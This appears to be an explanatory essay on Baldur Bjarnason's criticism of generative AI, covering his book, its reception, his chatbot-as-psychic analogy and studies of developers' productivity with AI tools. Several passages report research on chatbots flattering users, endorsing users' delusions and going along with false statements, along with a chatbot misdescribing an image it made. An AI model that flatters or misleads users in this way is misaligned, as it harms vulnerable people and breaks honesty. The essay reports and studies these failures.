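# Baldur Bjarnason's Criticism of Generative AI: Its Influence and Its Critics

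## What has Bjarnason argued about generative AI, and who has taken it up?

Baldur Bjarnason is an Icelandic web developer and self-published author who writes about software, publishing and, since 2023, generative AI. In his book *The Intelligence Illusion*, he warns businesses against adopting generative AI. He works from the small Icelandic town of Hveragerði and has built websites for more than twenty-five years. He came to web development through media and has no computer science degree. After a master's in interactive media in Bristol and a PhD, he worked in British publishing and then as a freelance consultant, often for non-profit organisations. In the *Interview with Baldur Bjarnason on writing, AI and media*, he says he still applies the research methods of his PhD to every technology he has to understand for a client.

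Bjarnason tends to write about "generative models" rather than "AI". These are systems that produce text, images or sound. Large language models (LLMs) are generative models that produce text. An LLM learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and by repeating that prediction it can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about the field, describes LLMs as the technology behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. LLMs sometimes present plausible falsehoods as fact, which most people call hallucinations and Bjarnason calls fabrications.

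A coding agent is an LLM that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human input. In *The AI cost of JavaScript frameworks*, for example, the web developer Nolan Lawson gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a written specification for a small Pokémon website and had it build the site from scratch five times with each of twelve sets of tools. The typical build took between eight and seventeen minutes, depending on the tools, and cost between about $2.70 and $5.

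When Bjarnason began his research, GitHub, a company that hosts programmers' code, had just announced Copilot, which suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. He was already studying machine learning and hoped it could help find bugs. By his own account, he started out optimistic and ended up horrified at the gap between what vendors promised and what the models did.

### The argument of the book

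The first edition of *The Intelligence Illusion* appeared at the end of April 2023 with the subtitle *A practical guide to the business risks of Generative AI*. Bjarnason (2023) wrote in the book that he had never seen such a gap between a technology's potential and his trust in the people making it. The second edition, which he sells as an ebook and in hardcover, is 40% longer, has 38 pages of references, and carries the blunter subtitle *Why generative models are bad for business*.

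Bjarnason's central claim is that LLMs are the wrong tool for the jobs vendors sell them for. In *Why I wrote The Intelligence Illusion*, he compares the vendors to someone selling Austin Minis for digging drainage ditches. The Mini is a good small car, but twenty more years of engineering would not make it a digger. This claim is much stronger than saying the tools of 2023 were immature, because it leaves little room for later versions to fix the problem.

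Many people find generative AI tools impressive because we mostly meet other people's reasoning in the form of language, so fluent text looks like the work of a mind. In *The Intelligence Illusion*, Bjarnason argues that this impression encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Someone who takes a chatbot for an expert overlooks its mistakes, gets a worse result than they would have produced alone, and feels more confident in it. If that is right, a firm learns very little from hearing that its staff like the tool.

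Most of the book lists what can go wrong with generative AI at work. Fabrications are hard to detect, which matters most in research and other knowledge work. Bjarnason argues that code assistants regularly suggest vulnerable code, and in *My writing on AI; the story so far* he adds that attackers can poison a model during its later training. Legal risks range from copyright in the training data to unlawful output, including child sexual abuse material, for which a firm that uses the model might be liable. The same request can also produce a good result once and a poor one the next time, so managers cannot plan around it.

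Lawson's benchmark gives that last complaint some support, even though it tested a model released years after the book. Given the same specification and no framework, the agent took about seven minutes on its fastest run and nearly nineteen on its slowest. When it used Google's Angular framework, two of the five sites it built refused outside connections, although the instructions covered that case. Lawson handled the variation by running everything several times and taking the median, which was cheap at three dollars a run.

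The chapter on programming is the most carefully reasoned of the excerpts Bjarnason has published. He argues that programmers with an assistant tend to accept the first suggestion that causes no errors, and that they miss flaws they would have noticed if they had typed the code themselves. To maintain quality, the suggestions must therefore be better than what the programmer would have written alone, and he doubts that a system trained on large amounts of average code can manage this. He had in mind tools that complete a line or a function. A coding agent that runs its own tests does some of the checking, which weakens his point about missed flaws but doesn't remove it.

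One of his arguments applies even if the enthusiasts are right and generative AI is a revolution. In that case its early products will date quickly, in a market full of fraud and speculation, so a rational believer will experiment with it but keep it out of the core business. A rational sceptic will keep it out too. In the interview he says that the manager in most danger is the "sceptical believer", who half expects a revolution, adopts early for fear of missing out, and hopes to limit the risk by confining the tool to parts of the business. That manager ends up relying on something that will soon be obsolete, and lacks the expertise to notice. I expect this holds best where replacing an early tool is expensive; a firm that rents a model by the month and can easily change supplier has much less to lose. Bjarnason doubts that the analysis matters much, because he thinks nobody involved in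 AI is being rational.

He advises firms to avoid large general-purpose models and never to give customers direct access to one. If they must use generative models, he recommends using them mostly to modify existing material. Towards the end of the book he calls ChatGPT "the opposite of good software". Bjarnason (2026) explains in *Have I hardened against LLMs?* that it is as if the makers had listed everything that makes software good and then implemented the reverse of each item. He allows very few exceptions. He is happy to let photo software pick out the sky in a picture, which takes machine learning but no generative model. By 2026, speech transcription was the only application of generative models that still seemed useful to him, but he warned against OpenAI's Whisper, which he had once used to caption his own videos, because it makes things up.

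### How the work travelled

Bjarnason published the book himself. He thinks a trade publisher would have wanted something broader and less useful to businesses, and that self-publishing earns more per reader but reaches fewer people. He did not pay for typesetting, cover design or line editing. A volunteer editor challenged every claim that lacked a reference, people in his network reviewed the drafts, and he had his parents read the book and quizzed them on it to find jargon he should remove. That is more checking than most self-published books get, though he chose the reviewers himself.

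Bjarnason found readers through his website and newsletter. In the first months of 2023 he posted more than a dozen essays on AI, covering subjects from copyright to healthcare, three of them extracts from the book. In a 2024 retrospective, *The Intelligence Illusion: stepping into a pile of 'AI'*, he gives no sales totals but reports that the book sold more slowly at first than his earlier book on software projects, *Out of the Software Crisis*, and then kept selling a few copies a month. He takes the steady sales as a sign that word of mouth had spread beyond his own contacts. At least three "best of 2023" lists included the book.

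Jeremy Keith, a web developer who has kept an online journal for more than two decades, was an early endorser. Halfway through the book, he praised its practical advice and copious citations, and said it had helped him separate hype from reality. Bjarnason (2023) reposted the praise on 17 May, less than three weeks after publication. Some of the other endorsements on the book's page were also first impressions. One reader had skimmed the middle, and another had bought the book that morning. George Walkley read it in advance, but he had once employed Bjarnason as a consultant. This doesn't make the praise insincere, but early endorsements are poor evidence of the book's lasting influence.

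Hidde de Vries, who works on web accessibility standards for the Dutch government, also recommended the book to his readers. He shared a line from a later post in which Bjarnason compares asking a chatbot for decisions or analysis to phoning a psychic.

Keith's February 2025 journal entry, *Reason*, is a better test because he began on the other side. He had linked to an essay by the novelist Robin Sloan, who asked whether the prospect of life-saving "super-science" might justify LLMs, and had called it fair and balanced. After reading Bjarnason's replies, Keith (2025) decided that Sloan was relying on vibes and Bjarnason on facts, and wrote "I'm on Team Baldur". He also argued that if the tools are going to become less harmful, that is a reason to hold off until they do, since companies do not change their behaviour when customers reward them for it.

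This is the clearest case of Bjarnason changing a reader's mind, but the change was modest. Keith revised his opinion of Sloan's essay, but he had already endorsed the book almost two years before, and he does not mention giving up any tool as a result. Only twenty-one people, including Bjarnason, liked the entry.

Two responses to the entry show agreement with Bjarnason, which is easily mistaken for influence. Miriam Suzanne, another web developer, had just published a harsher essay, in which she refused to discuss the usefulness of products whose makers' politics she regards as eugenicist. She wrote it before she knew of the exchange with Sloan and added a note recommending Bjarnason's posts only afterwards, so her position did not come from them. Phil Gyford wrote that he agreed with everything that Keith, Bjarnason, Suzanne and a fourth blogger, Michelle Barker, had said, but this reveals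 little about how he reached that view.

Lawson is the oddest case, because he takes up Bjarnason's remark about programmers' habits but not his advice about generative models. He opens his benchmark by complaining that web developers choose their tools on vibes, and cites Bjarnason's description of programming as a pop culture, an idea Bjarnason credits in the interview to the programming pioneer Alan Kay. Lawson then has coding agents build the same website about sixty times.

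### Beyond web development

In 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of LLMs, brought Bjarnason a different audience. Two friends had sent him "The LLMentalist Effect", a 2023 essay in which Bjarnason likens chatbots to a psychic's con. In *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, Marcus shared its two summary tables with his newsletter's readers and called the essay "Both damning and correct". He had long thought LLMs severely limited and was baffled that others took them so seriously. The essay offered him an explanation of their mistake without requiring him to change his own view. The blog post *A psychic's con* (2025) also discussed the essay and objected to some of its rhetoric.

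The one book known to cite Bjarnason is John Warner's *More Than Words* (2025), about writing and the teaching of writing. Warner urges people to stop saying that ChatGPT reads, writes or thinks, and says that anyone who believes it does is indulging in "Baldur Bjarnason's 'intelligence illusion.'" Leslie Taylor, a professor of English, quotes the passage in *Why Human Work Still Matters as AI Advances*, a review for the American Association of University Professors. In his endorsement of the second edition of Bjarnason's guide, Warner says that he uses the idea in almost every talk he gives on AI. This looks like the most substantial use anyone has made of Bjarnason's work. Warner brought the idea to teachers, most of whom were unlikely to read a guide to business risk, and applied it to a question that the guide barely covers.

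Journalism has one notable quotation of Bjarnason, in Streitfeld's New York Times article *Silicon Valley Confronts the Idea That the 'Singularity' Is Here* (June 2023). Bjarnason said that believers in the singularity, a supposed moment when technology changes life radically, sounded like "monks in the year 1000 talking about the Rapture". He came to regard his appearance in the article as a misfortune. In the retrospective he complains that the article understated how critical he is, and that it seemed to avoid quoting the women and people of colour who lead the discussion of AI's harms.

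He then decided against becoming a pundit. For some weeks he answered every media request with an apology and a list of people he considered better qualified, including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The requests soon stopped. His small presence in the press is therefore partly his own doing and is not a verdict on his work.

The only known citations of Bjarnason outside blogs and newsletters are in one book and one newspaper article. No scholarly paper is known to cite him, although citation indexes can easily miss a self-published ebook.

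### What readers did next

This shows that people read Bjarnason and that some found his phrases useful, but there is much less evidence that he changed what anyone does. One reviewer who put the book on a "best of 2023" list said it had deepened an existing scepticism. A reader wrote to him in 2026 that the technology now seemed useful only for a few specific purposes. No firm has said publicly that it dropped or declined a generative model because of the book.

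The only change in behaviour that Bjarnason reports was the opposite of what he wanted. He wrote in 2024 that some readers felt they now had a handle on the risks and took this as an excuse to go "all-in on ChatGPT". He also came to think that he had misjudged the market, because enthusiasts wanted research that let them ignore the critics, while his own followers cared more about jobs and politics than about whether the software worked. That left people with no strong feelings either way, who tend not to buy books on the subject.

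Criticising generative AI cost Bjarnason money. Werdmuller, who writes about the internet and society, quotes him as saying that the experience was "brutal" and that recovering financially would probably take a few years. His book sold moderately well, but it lacked the "opportunity multipliers" of other topics. A book on software projects can bring a consultant clients who want help with their own, but Bjarnason found no such demand for a consultant whose only message is to leave AI alone and look again in three years. Werdmuller had also noticed, on a smaller scale, that people unsubscribed from his newsletter whenever he criticised AI.

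The book is probably only part of the explanation. In the interview, Bjarnason says his freelance work was shrinking because contacts in the industry had lost their jobs and non-profits had lost their funding. He says writing had become a smaller but more reliable source of income. The next book he has announced, *The Magic Toy Factory*, is about management.

Bjarnason gave his fullest account of the reception in May 2026, when he answered the reader who had asked whether his views on LLMs had hardened. He replied that his view of the technology had not changed, but his view of the industry had. He asked the reader to imagine a report on the use of lead paint in consumer products. The report lists many harms in neutral language, including the deaths of children. To show that the author has done the homework, it also mentions a vendor's doubtful claim that lead paint makes production a few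 per cent cheaper. Most of those who respond to the report seize on the saving and start planning to use lead paint "more safely" now that they know the hazards. He writes that when he spells out what the harms mean, people call him an extremist.

The comparison conveys his frustration well, but it assumes the point in dispute. Everyone now agrees that lead paint poisons people and that the saving was trivial. Many of the managers he has in mind believe that generative models save them a great deal, so they see themselves as weighing a large benefit against manageable risks. Bjarnason had used a better comparison two weeks earlier in his essay *The old world of tech is dying and the new cannot be born*, where he likened LLMs to leaded petrol, which may benefit an individual driver but is catastrophic when everybody uses it. That comparison allows that an experienced programmer might gain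 something, and explains why Bjarnason would still object.

I also think the book invited the response he deplores. Its first subtitle promised a practical guide to business risks, and people usually consult such a guide about something they are considering doing. He deliberately kept the tone neutral. He left out the environmental damage, partly because others covered it better and partly because he thought managers would not care. A manager who reads a list of business risks will naturally try to manage them. Bjarnason had hoped that readers would draw the conclusion for themselves. He is especially disappointed in his fellow web developers, who have taken up LLMs "in a big way".

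## Does the comparison between chatbots and psychics hold?

Bjarnason's book maintains that the intelligence of chatbots is an illusion, and he compares them to psychics to explain why so many people fall for it. The comparison began as a short note in May 2023, where he wrote that ChatGPT's training in effect rewards answers that feel accurate, and that the AI bubble might rest on "the accidental automation of a carnival psychic con". In *'The LLMentalist Effect', and other links* he recalls that he kept convincing himself he had to be wrong, because the idea was "too dumb to be true". He published the full argument in July 2023 as "The LLMentalist Effect".

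### How a psychic's reading works

In a cold reading, a psychic seems to know a stranger's life by making guesses that suit almost anyone, watching the reaction, following up the hits and hurrying past the misses. Bjarnason lists several tactics. The "rainbow ruse" credits the client with a trait and its opposite, such as a calm temper that can turn very angry. A "vanishing negative", such as "you don't play the piano?", lets the psychic claim a hit whatever the answer. The client supplies most of the meaning. 18Forty's *AI Knows You Better Than You Think. That's a Problem* quotes the psychologist Ray Hyman, who wrote that the psychic only has to make a plausible case for why the reading should fit and "the client will do the rest."

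Psychologists call this subjective validation, which means that people judge a statement true because they can find a personal meaning in it. A special case is the Forer effect, the tendency to take a vague, general description for an accurate account of oneself. It is named after Bertram Forer, who described a classroom experiment on it in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He had 39 psychology students fill in a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, and a week later gave each of them a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches all contained the same thirteen statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book. The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4, four gave it 3 and one gave it 2, for an average of 4.26.

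The students also marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. On average they marked 10.2 of the thirteen as true, and only two students marked them all as true. At least fourteen of the sixteen who called the sketch perfect had therefore marked some part of it as false or uncertain. The most critical student marked only five statements as true but gave the questionnaire 4 out of 5. Forer concluded that people go wrong more easily when they judge a whole sketch than when they judge its statements one by one.

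### From the psychic to the chatbot

Bjarnason breaks the psychic's act into six steps and matches each to a part of using a chatbot. First, the audience selects itself, since sceptics stay away and enthusiasts come back. Hype then sets the scene, as dimmed lights do in a theatre. He thinks even the vendors' warnings help, because "early days" and "hallucinations" give people a ready excuse for every mistake. In the third step, the user's prompt supplies the context. Bjarnason says most people take the answer, or reword the prompt until they get what they wanted, and leave without ever falling for the effect.

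Users who stay to talk then test themselves. They feel that the reply addresses them personally, although in Bjarnason's view it is only a statistically likely continuation of their own words. Each new question brings another plausible reply for them to validate, and this loop strengthens their belief. Eventually they conclude that the machine thinks and start telling others.

Bjarnason attributes the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which vendors use to turn a raw LLM into a chatbot. People rank several responses from the model. The vendor trains a second model to predict those rankings, then uses its scores to train the first. Bjarnason argues that a ranking cannot single out the one false sentence in a conversation, and that low-paid raters have neither the time nor the expertise to check facts. They go by tone and sentence structure, so the training rewards answers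 that merely sound right. He thinks this happened by accident, and that the developers fooled themselves, as some sincere astrologers do.

The essay is hard to refute on its own terms. Bjarnason says that clever people who want to believe make the best marks and that user reports cannot expose the problem, so an expert's praise for a chatbot counts as further evidence of the con. A check that does not depend on the user's impression could settle the matter, but he offers none. He says a blog post by Terence Eden about Forer statements in chatbot replies gave him the idea, but he does not analyse any replies himself.

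### Ranum's objections

Gary Marcus endorsed the essay, but the blogger Marcus Ranum rejected most of it in *A psychic's con*. Bjarnason had given two possible explanations for why chatbots seem intelligent. Either the industry has accidentally created a new kind of mind based on unknown principles, or the intelligence exists only in the user's head. Ranum proposed a third, that developers deliberately imitated parts of human cognition well enough that some of the results look lifelike. He compared this to an app that rolls dice for a tabletop role-playing game. Players can use the number it produces, and nobody calls it an illusion just because there are no physical dice.

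The third option exposes a gap in Bjarnason's argument. Ranum also disputes the claim that LLMs share no meaningful mechanism with brains, citing associative memory. The name of a tank calls up facts and images in a person, and an LLM can retrieve them too. This shows that the results are similar, but they could come from very different mechanisms. In a discussion of the essay on the forum feddit.it, a commenter who agreed with Bjarnason wondered whether any model of biological intelligence is understood well enough to compare machines with.

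Ranum also argues that Bjarnason mistakes a component for the whole system. He compares calling an LLM a generator of plausible text to judging a stroke patient's intelligence by whether the brain's speech area still works. This objection is stronger for a coding agent, which runs its program and reads the errors, than for a chatbot that only writes text.

Ranum also says that chatbots' actual answers are far too specific to be cold reading, and that Bjarnason could easily have checked this. When Ranum polished a short Japanese blade, the surface looked as if he had rubbed it with chocolate. ChatGPT told him that the blade's traditional steel needs very different stones from the modern steel he had learned on, and listed what to try next. A human teacher confirmed the diagnosis by phone the next day. Another time, ChatGPT gave him the right commands for cutting a 3D model into three pieces.

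Some of his evidence is weaker. When he reported that the pattern on the blade had suddenly appeared, ChatGPT replied that this was supposed to happen at about that point, which a psychic could also have said. He also had it describe his character, and called the result "brutal. And true." Forer showed that people will also confirm a description that fits everybody, so this kind of confirmation is worthless.

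Several of Ranum's readers sided with Bjarnason, at least in part. Ian King argued that developers train chatbots to win the user's approval, so a chatbot seems as intelligent as the user wants it to. Ranum replied that training aims for high-quality answers for people in general as well as for the individual, and that humans also adapt what they say to their listeners. But he admitted that when he deliberately gets facts wrong, ChatGPT goes along with the errors. Another commenter, dangerousbeans, thought Ranum got useful answers because he steered the conversation well, and that someone who typed in conspiracy theories would get worse ones. A reader in a Tildes discussion of the essay made much the same defence as King, that developers tune LLMs to satisfy users whether or not the answers are true.

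Bjarnason is not known to have replied to Ranum. In May 2026 he still described generative models as deceptive in design because they play into anthropomorphism and confirmation bias.

### Do people credit chatbots with too much?

Dunc, the reader who had brought the essay to Ranum's attention, suspected that much of the disagreement came from people talking about different things. Bjarnason does make two claims without separating them, that people credit chatbots with more than they deserve and that there is no ability behind the impression. The evidence for the first claim is strong.

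*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024) repeated Forer's trick with AI as one of the supposed sources. The 238 participants gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played an investment game. They then read three predictions about their future as investors, supposedly based on astrology, their personality and an AI analysis of their play. In fact, the predictions were generic and not based on anything the participants had done. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who would do better than average, and the other half that they were impulsive and would do worse.

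On a seven-point scale of validity, the baseline estimate for the flattering AI prediction was 5.10. The astrological version scored 0.66 lower, while the personality version scored about the same as the AI one. Unflattering predictions scored 1.19 lower whatever their source. An analytic thinking style did not significantly reduce belief in the predictions, which fits Bjarnason's remark about clever marks but does not show that clever people are more susceptible. Participants never talked to a chatbot, so the experiment measures how far people trust a prediction labelled "AI".

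The comparison with psychics is literally true when people use chatbots for fortune-telling. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examined Chinese social media posts about divination with LLMs, in which many users call the DeepSeek chatbot highly, even "scarily", accurate. The paper attributes this to the Forer effect, confirmation bias, and people's greater readiness to post about astonishing hits than dull misses. In *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), the most common emotional reaction, found in 34.45% of posts, was surprise that a prediction had matched reality. Many of these users took the match as proof that the reading worked.

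Research on flattery partly supports what Bjarnason says about human ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that eleven leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering responses as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A vendor that trains on such preferences will therefore tend to produce a flattering model. These findings do not show that ratings reward only tone, or that they teach models the vanishing negative.

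*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested older and newer models on 589 stretches of conversation from eighteen people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The models replied at each of the user's turns, and another LLM judged the replies. OpenAI's older GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the user's delusion, in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rates of sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, ranged from 9.9% to 37.6% across models.

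These rates do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose conversations that had already gone wrong. The effect of length is more informative. Another hundred messages of earlier conversation raised the delusional rate by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for what the chatbot had already said. Bjarnason had written that the illusion takes hold in long and repeated conversations, but he thought this was because users persuade themselves. Moore and colleagues found that the models' replies also get worse.

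The essay's comparison is harder to apply to a chatbot that endorses a user's delusion. Forer's sketch worked because it fitted everyone, but the chatbot has to respond to what that particular user believes. Because this flattery is tailored, it may be more dangerous than a psychic's generalities.

### Is there any ability behind the impression?

Someone can accept the comparison and still find LLMs useful. The blogger behind LLMentalist, a site named after Bjarnason's essay, agrees that the models have mentalist-like qualities but thinks people can use them responsibly. Whether the models have any real ability is a separate question.

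Thirty-four of the 39 students accepted Forer's eleventh statement, which described them as sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. Almost nothing a student did could contradict that description, so their agreement can't be used to judge the questionnaire it was supposedly based on.

Now suppose that a user asks an LLM for a function that takes a year and reports whether it is a leap year. Before looking at the code, the user writes down four correct answers: no for 2023, yes for 2024, no for 1900 and yes for 2000. (A century year is a leap year only if it divides by 400.) The model might offer this:

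`year % 4 == 0`

The code checks whether the year divides by four. It looks right, and a programmer in a hurry might accept it. Subjective validation could help explain that mistake. But the function answers yes for 1900, so it fails the test. A correct version is:

`year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

This function passes all four tests, and would do so whatever the user thought of the model and even if no user were present. Subjective validation cannot explain that result, because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression. The closest equivalent to a cold reading would be a function that always answers no. It would be right for 303 of every 400 years but would fail two of the four tests, because the correct answer depends on the year.

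Bjarnason could reply that leap-year functions are common in the training data and that the model just reproduced one. He says that an LLM has a response, or a variation on one, for almost anything a user can think of. That is a fair answer to someone who claims that the model understands calendars, but it doesn't defend the psychic comparison, because finding or adapting a correct solution is an ability, and the user did not supply the solution here. The tests, though, cover only the cases that someone thought of, and they protect the user much less if the model also writes them. Like test results, a computer-checked mathematical proof doesn't depend on anyone's impression. A developer's sense of working faster is closer to the ratings that Forer collected.

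Chatbots' mistakes also fit the comparison badly. A competent psychic avoids statements that the client can disprove on the spot. One of Ranum's commenters, sonofrojblake, who has practised cold reading, asked an image generator for a dragon facing right and got one facing left. When he asked the chatbot which way it faced, the chatbot said right. He took this as proof that the system understands nothing. The error was serious, but it was also specific and obvious. Bjarnason himself complains that chatbots produce such fabrications all the time, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that their answers are generic.

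Critics can fairly say that Bjarnason relies too heavily on analogy, both here and when he writes about Austin Minis and lead paint. Comparing chatbots to psychics suggests how an illusion might arise, but it cannot show that a given answer is an illusion. Forer mentions a method that could have tested the claim, in which judges try to match descriptions to the people they describe. Bjarnason could have collected a chatbot's replies to ten users who each asked a different question, shuffled them, and asked each user to pick out their own. If the replies were as generic as he says, the users would be right about one time in ten.

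## Can developers judge AI tools by using them?

Most programmers decide whether an AI tool helps them by trying it. In June 2025 Bjarnason published *Trusting your own judgement on AI is a huge risk*, an essay arguing that this is as unreliable as judging astrology by having one's chart read. He says LLMs produce plausible answers, which feel like good ones because of the Forer effect. Being clever does not help, he writes, because the tricks bypass reasoning altogether, and he cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on persuasion. He wants the software industry to wait for impartial studies, as medicine does with naturopathy and promising new drugs.

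The essay brought him more replies than he could handle, so he withdrew from the argument. After a break, he condensed his case to four points in *Avoiding generative models is the rational and responsible thing to do*.

1. Individuals can hardly ever assess these tools by experimenting on themselves. The tools trigger biases, the results vary from one attempt to the next, and the harms fall unevenly, as a drug's side effects do.
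2. Research on software and productivity is very poor and mostly marketing, and few people in tech have the training to notice. ("You may disagree with this, but you'd be wrong.")
3. The AI bubble is so large that everybody is biased or works for someone who is. Nobody can tell how far it has affected a particular study, so readers must assume that it has affected all of them.
4. People who half-understand a technology fall back on the judgement of peers and authorities, and in tech these are almost certainly wrong or biased about generative models.

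Bjarnason says the result is "a homeopathic superstition" that convinces a whole community it is getting faster and healthier. He argues that the responsible course is to wait until the AI bubble pops.

His two medical comparisons differ. A homeopathic remedy has no active ingredient, so any benefit is only the patient's impression, whereas a promising drug may well work, and researchers run trials to find out. The case for waiting needs only the drug comparison, and LLMs could still turn out to be very useful if that comparison holds.

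### What programmers replied

The essay set off a long argument on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Simon Willison, a software blogger, wrote that Bjarnason begins with how easily people fool themselves and ignore clear evidence, then spends the rest of the essay dismissing clear evidence that LLMs help programmers. Willison hoped Bjarnason would reconsider if research contradicted him, but didn't expect much good research because productivity is so hard to measure.

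Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher, barely engaged with the argument. He pointed out that the essay was a kind of sequel to one in which Bjarnason had explained the popularity of LLMs and two web development tools as "labour arbitrage", and he treated the earlier essay's title as self-evidently absurd. Another commenter thought that essay defended its title reasonably well. Ptacek had a stake in the dispute, since days before he had published *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*, which drew 695 comments on Hacker News within two hours (Willison, 2025).

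Others objected that developers never wait for trials before using a tool. The commenter tengbretson asked whether peer review had ever validated digging foundations with an excavator instead of a shovel. That comparison is weak, because anyone can see how deep a hole is. Another commenter, colonCapitalDee, planned to use the tools, listen to other users and follow the scientific consensus once there was one. A third, rblatz, asked for proof that one programming language is better than another. Bjarnason is consistent here, since his essay also dismisses most of the debate over the language TypeScript as anecdotal gossip. But a developer who applied his standard to every tool could never start a project.

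The most useful defence came from agentultra, who said that research on software development is "woefully underfunded and incomplete" and that anecdotes cannot fill the gap. Later work bears this out. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed the literature on coding assistants and counted 187 markers of productivity, of which a typical study uses about five. Part of the difficulty is that teams' features, bugs and estimates come in no standard size, which leads the consultant James Shore to conclude in *Measuring AI’s Impact on Delivery Speed* (2026) that software development has no objective measure of speed. This supports the claim that the research is poor but doesn't show that most of it is marketing.

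### The Cloudflare library

Much of the thread concerned code that Bjarnason had used as an example. Kenton Varda, an engineer at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had used AI to write a library for OAuth, the standard that lets one application use a person's account on another without the password. He said so in the documentation and included his prompts in the project's history. Two months later someone posted the library to Hacker News, and people often cited it to show what AI could do.

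Bjarnason objected that the exercise had no controls, and that outsiders had to take Cloudflare's word that the code was as good as another method would have produced. He doubted that it was, given the "beginner nature" of the security defects already found. One of them was serious. After a user approves a request, an OAuth server sends the browser back to the application with a code that unlocks the account. Varda's library skipped the required check that the return address was on the application's approved list, so an attacker could substitute another address and collect the code.

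Varda joined the thread and agreed that this was "OAuth 101 stuff". The check had been on his list, and when the report came in, his first reaction was "There's no way we have that bug, I checked for that." He blamed himself, not the AI, and said he would have been equally at fault if he had missed the error in a colleague's code. A critic, kiitos, replied that this was the problem, because review had failed to make up for the lower quality of generated code.

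One bug cannot settle that, since nobody knows what Varda would have missed in code he had typed himself. Bjarnason was wrong that outsiders had to trust Cloudflare about the code's quality, because the code was public and they could compare it with the many handwritten OAuth libraries. He was right that there was no control, which matters most for judging how much time the AI saved. Varda's candour also helps Bjarnason's case a little, because it shows that an expert who was looking for this very mistake sincerely remembered ruling it out.

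### METR's trials

A month later, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment much like the one Bjarnason had asked for. The researchers, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited sixteen developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

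The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes when AI was allowed. A developer who believed AI had saved 20% would have thought the same job needed nearly 150 minutes without it.

The measured times came largely from the developers' own records, so they knew roughly how long each task had taken. They misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which a programmer who simply tries a tool never finds out. This strongly supports Bjarnason's first point. It also weakens Willison's appeal to clear evidence, since much of that evidence was programmers' reports about themselves. To his credit, Willison (2025) told his readers about the result within days.

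Developers also sometimes underestimate how much an AI tool helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, in which freelancers completed a small, self-contained task 56% faster with the assistant but guessed that they had gained about 35%. The comparison to a psychic's con does not explain this well, because clients do not usually underrate a psychic. A simpler explanation is that developers seem to be bad at estimating a tool's effect on their speed in general.

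In principle, a developer could copy METR's method on their own by flipping a coin before each task to decide whether to use AI, but the results would be noisy. Even with 246 tasks, METR could only place the slowdown between 2% and 39%. A single developer in the trial contributed about fifteen tasks. A sample that small would give a range roughly four times as wide, so it could reveal only a very large effect.

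METR's finding applied to developers who knew their code extremely well and used tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up the same developers. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks in this trial took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (with a range from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include the possibility of no effect.

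By then the method was failing. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Another said "my head's going to explode" at the thought of doing too much work without AI. Some ran several agents at once, so the hours spent on one task were no longer a useful measure. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its figures. In a later progress report, METR (2026) wrote that newer models seemed to bring "material acceleration".

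That is probably right, but part of the reasoning is circular. The missing tasks bias the result downwards only if the developers were right about where AI would save them most time, and the first trial had shown how wrong such expectations can be. The follow-up does remove the slowdown as an argument against the tools of 2026, but it gives no new reason to trust developers' own estimates.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people may use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building in an hour a dashboard that would once have taken a week. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest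 estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated.

### More code, but how much more software?

The larger studies of 2026 mostly avoid asking developers how they feel. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times or not at all. After a firm adopted coding agents, its programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more changes for review. The number of issues they resolved, a measure of work that has gone into use, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Review had become the bottleneck. It took longer, and reviewers left more comments and sent more changes back for revision.

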